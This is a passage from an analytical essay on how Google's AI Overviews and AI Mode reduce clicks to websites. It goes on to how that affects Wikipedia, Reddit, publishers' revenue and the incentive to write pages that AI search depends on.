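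The experiment by Wang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is better evidence. As Search Engine Journal describes it, the researchers observed participants for three days, then randomly assigned them for a week to ordinary Google, Google with AI Overviews hidden, or AI Mode. The AI Mode group made 94.7% of its searches in AI Mode. Click-through to outside sites fell by 18.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.3 to 22.2. The share of people who clicked through to Reddit fell by 21.2 points, to news sites by 12.5 and to Wikipedia by 9.9. These people also had fewer search sessions, which further reduced the chances for websites to get a visit.

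Unlike in the earlier experiment, the researchers found no sign that AI Mode made more people drop out. Hiding AI Overviews raised click-through by 8.8 points where the extension worked, but a change to Google's page stopped it from hiding about half of the overviews.

The effect would probably be smaller among people who choose AI Mode, because they can use ordinary search when they want a website. Of the 309 AI Mode participants who answered an open question, 47 complained that they had trouble reaching particular sites. The loss to websites also depends on how many searches take place in AI Mode. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* reports that 0.34% of searches moved into AI Mode in the first four months of 2026. Similarweb put AI Mode's share at 6.8% by October. If those searches lost clicks at the same rate as in the experiment, Google's overall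 click-through rate would fall by about 1.3 points.

That loss could grow quickly if Google stops letting users choose. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* reports that since August 2026, Google has opened a full AI Mode-style answer by default for some queries, which pushes ordinary links further down the page.

### Google's reply

Google says AI Overviews send websites better visitors. According to PPC Land, Liz Reid, then in charge of Search products, called these visits "higher-quality clicks" in 2025 and said they led to longer engagement. Google also disputed Pew's finding, saying the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

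Agarwal and Sen tested the claim about quality by measuring how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left a website within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. None of these differed between people who saw overviews and people who didn't, so the clicks that websites lost seem to have been as good as the ones they kept. People who saw overviews weren't more satisfied with Google either. Both groups rated their satisfaction at about 4 out of 5.

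Total clicks could still be roughly stable, as Google says, if people are searching more. To make up for a 13% loss, searches would have to rise by about 15%. But Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched when they hid the overviews, so the overviews don't seem to be causing that increase. A stable total could also include large gains for some websites and large losses for others.

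Google could settle this by hiding AI Overviews from a random sample of users and publishing how many clicks websites received from them and from everyone else. Instead, as noted earlier, it has made claims about queries and clicks without publishing the figures behind them. Site owners can see data for their own sites in Google's Search Console, but not for the web as a whole.

### Wikipedia lost visitors and Reddit gained comments

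*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures how much traffic Wikipedia lost to AI summaries. It compares about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, because Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but didn't bring them to the European Union until 2025.

Average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles between the five months before May 2024 and the eight months from May onwards. For the German articles they fell by 10.8%. The estimated effect of AI Overviews is the part of the English decline that the German articles didn't share:

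$$1 - \frac{1-0.157}{1-0.108} \approx 0.055$$

A comparison with French articles gives a fall of 4.8%. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. In the first version of the paper, they estimated a fall of about 15%. Other papers still cite that estimate, but the October 2026 revision replaces it with these smaller figures.

Most of the decline in English traffic therefore had other causes, such as the time of year or the spread of chatbots. The estimate also includes many readers who never saw an overview, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If AI Overviews had affected only Americans, their visits would have fallen by 12 to 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because Google extended the overviews to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024. The comparison could also be wrong if something else affected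 German and English readers differently that year, such as the summer's European football championship in Germany.

Reddit seems to have gained activity from Google's AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tracked 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. It compared communities that the overviews could cite with adult communities, which Google includes in its ordinary results but bars the overviews from citing. After the overviews spread to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the citable communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

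Comments increased 2.3 times as much in communities built on opinions and personal experience as in factual ones. The researchers' explanation is that a summary can fully answer a question about the capital of France, but someone wondering what it's like to live in Paris will want to read the whole discussion. After Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, experience-based communities lost all of their extra gain in comments and 59% of their extra gain in commenters.

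These results depend on the assumption that adult communities would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the rest of Reddit. Even if it holds, few other websites can expect a similar benefit, because Reddit licenses its posts to Google and AI Overviews cite it unusually often. Fewer people clicked through to Reddit in the forced AI Mode experiment, which suggests that Reddit's gain also depends on how Google presents the answers.

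### From visits to income

For many websites, a lost visit means lost advertising income. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in its overviews carried display advertising. When a reader stops at the overview, the owner of such a page earns no advertising income from that search, but Google can still show its own advertisements, sometimes above the overview.

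Even a modest loss of traffic can make a site unprofitable, because an article costs the same to write however many people read it. Suppose a site earns $100,000 a year, half of it from search visitors, and spends $95,000. If it loses 13% of its search visitors, its income drops by $6,500 and its $5,000 profit becomes a $1,500 loss.

Publishers report losses far above 13%. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* cites figures from the analytics firm Chartbeat showing that Google's search referrals to publishers fell by 34% in a year. Small publishers lost 60% and large ones 22%. Publishers' total traffic fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, so many still had plenty of readers from elsewhere. The experiments and the Chartbeat figures cover different periods and websites, but the size of the difference suggests that AI Overviews either hurt publishers more than other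 sites or were only one cause of the decline.

Changes in ranking are another possible cause, but British publishers say these don't explain the whole decline. According to Digiday, many magazine brands told the UK's competition regulator that their click-through rates had fallen by 10 to 25% in a year even where their rankings were stable. Publishers have an interest in blaming Google, since they want regulators to limit its use of their work.

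The most striking cases are even harder to interpret. The music site Stereogum attributes the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue to AI Overviews, according to Xu and colleagues. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, UCLA Anderson Review reports. But AI Overviews launched in the United States more than two years into that three-year period.

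Wikipedia carries no advertising, so when it loses readers it loses potential donors and editors rather than ad revenue. This loss could matter more in the long run, because people often become contributors after years of reading, but it is much harder to measure than a fall in revenue.

### From income to writing

The best evidence that people are publishing less comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of questions fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to 2024 research by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, cited by Zhang and colleagues.

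This decline came from programmers having less need to post questions once ChatGPT could answer them, not from lost advertising income. An unposted question is worse for an index than a lost visit because it never becomes a page. The answer stays in a private conversation, where other programmers can't find it.

Models can answer many questions about old programming languages, partly because programmers spent years discussing those languages in public. A new language won't have such a record if its users ask chatbots instead. It will still have official documentation, but that often leaves out the odd errors people discover only by using the language.

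Other sites don't show such a clear decline. Burtch, Lee and Chen found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow but not noticeably on Reddit, and they attribute the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit comments increased after AI Overviews spread, but the number of new posts didn't clearly change. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles, but Lyu and colleagues found only weaker evidence that people edited them less.

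The evidence on commercial publishers is mostly individual cases. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". Business Insider cut a fifth of its staff and presumably publishes less. But these cases can't show that publishing has fallen overall, because they leave out new sites and sites that are hiring.

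A better test would take similar sites that lost different amounts of search traffic and compare how much each published before and after AI answers arrived. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) warn of "dramatic reductions in the incentives" to create information, but they present this as a possibility and call for more causal research. For now, it is reasonable to infer that lost visits are causing commercial sites to publish less, but only a few examples support this.

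### More pages, but a worse index

The web could keep growing even if people write less, because language models can write pages cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page earns 1 cent per visit. An article that costs $200 to research and write needs 20,000 visits to break even, while a page that a model writes for 20 cents needs only 20. Suppose AI answers then reduce visits to both by 40%. An article that would have had 25,000 visits gets 15,000 and loses money. A model-written page that would have had 100 gets 60 and still makes a profit. Lost traffic therefore discourages expensive articles first and may barely affect the cheapest pages.

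Some machine-written pages are useful. For example, a model can turn a council's spending records into a readable table. But if a model writes a page from its stored knowledge, another model of similar quality gains little by retrieving it. In the toy model, such pages make the index bigger but don't change $i$, the chance that the index contains what a model needs.

Such pages can also make mistakes look like evidence. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. In about a third of those cases, the page conflicted with the claim, and in the rest, the text the researchers retrieved didn't address it. If someone publishes an answer with an unsupported claim as an article, another assistant may retrieve the article and cite it as a source.

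A search engine can leave bad pages out of its index or rank them low, so the quality of its AI answers depends more on the pages it selects than on the average page. Xu and colleagues found that websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, but Aral and colleagues found that AI search used fewer highly credible sources than traditional search. The two teams used different credibility ratings, and Aral's team collected its results in 2024 and 2025, before the other study. Neither comparison shows whether the supply of good pages is shrinking, so the last step of the erosion argument is also an inference.

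If the index gets worse, its coverage of new subjects should suffer first. It already holds decades of old pages, and most of them will remain even if their authors stop writing. But the tests of stored knowledge showed that models need the index most for recent and obscure subjects, and people have to keep researching and writing about those.

### Why the surviving pages could cost more

The best remaining websites could become more valuable even as the index gets worse. In the toy model, suppose a language model can answer half of all questions from memory ($k = 0.5$) and uses what it retrieves correctly 90% of the time ($r = 0.9$). If the index contains what the language model needs for 90% of the other questions, it answers 90.5% of all questions correctly. Suppose two websites cover the same tenth of the questions it looks up. Removing either one from the index would not make the answers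 worse, so neither can charge much.

Now suppose one of the two sites closes, along with others that were the only sources for another fifth of the questions the model looks up. The index's coverage falls to 70%, and the model gets 81.5% of questions right. The surviving site is now the only source for its tenth of the looked-up questions. Accuracy would fall by a further 4.5 percentage points if it left the index, so an AI company would pay to keep it. The site can therefore charge far more than before, even though the index as a whole has become less useful.

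The site's owner receives this higher price, and the index's owner may have to pay it. Large publishers are the most likely to benefit because, as Agarwal and Sen point out, they may be able to negotiate licences while small ones lack the bargaining power. A local paper may be the only source on its town's council, but too few people ask about the council for an AI company to negotiate with the paper. If many good publishers withheld their work instead of licensing it, AI answers could get worse for everyone.

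Higher prices could also encourage people to publish more, but only if the payments cover the cost of the work. At the tenth of a cent per page used earlier to estimate crawling costs, a $200 article would need 200,000 paid fetches to break even, compared with the 20,000 human visits it needed when each brought in a cent.
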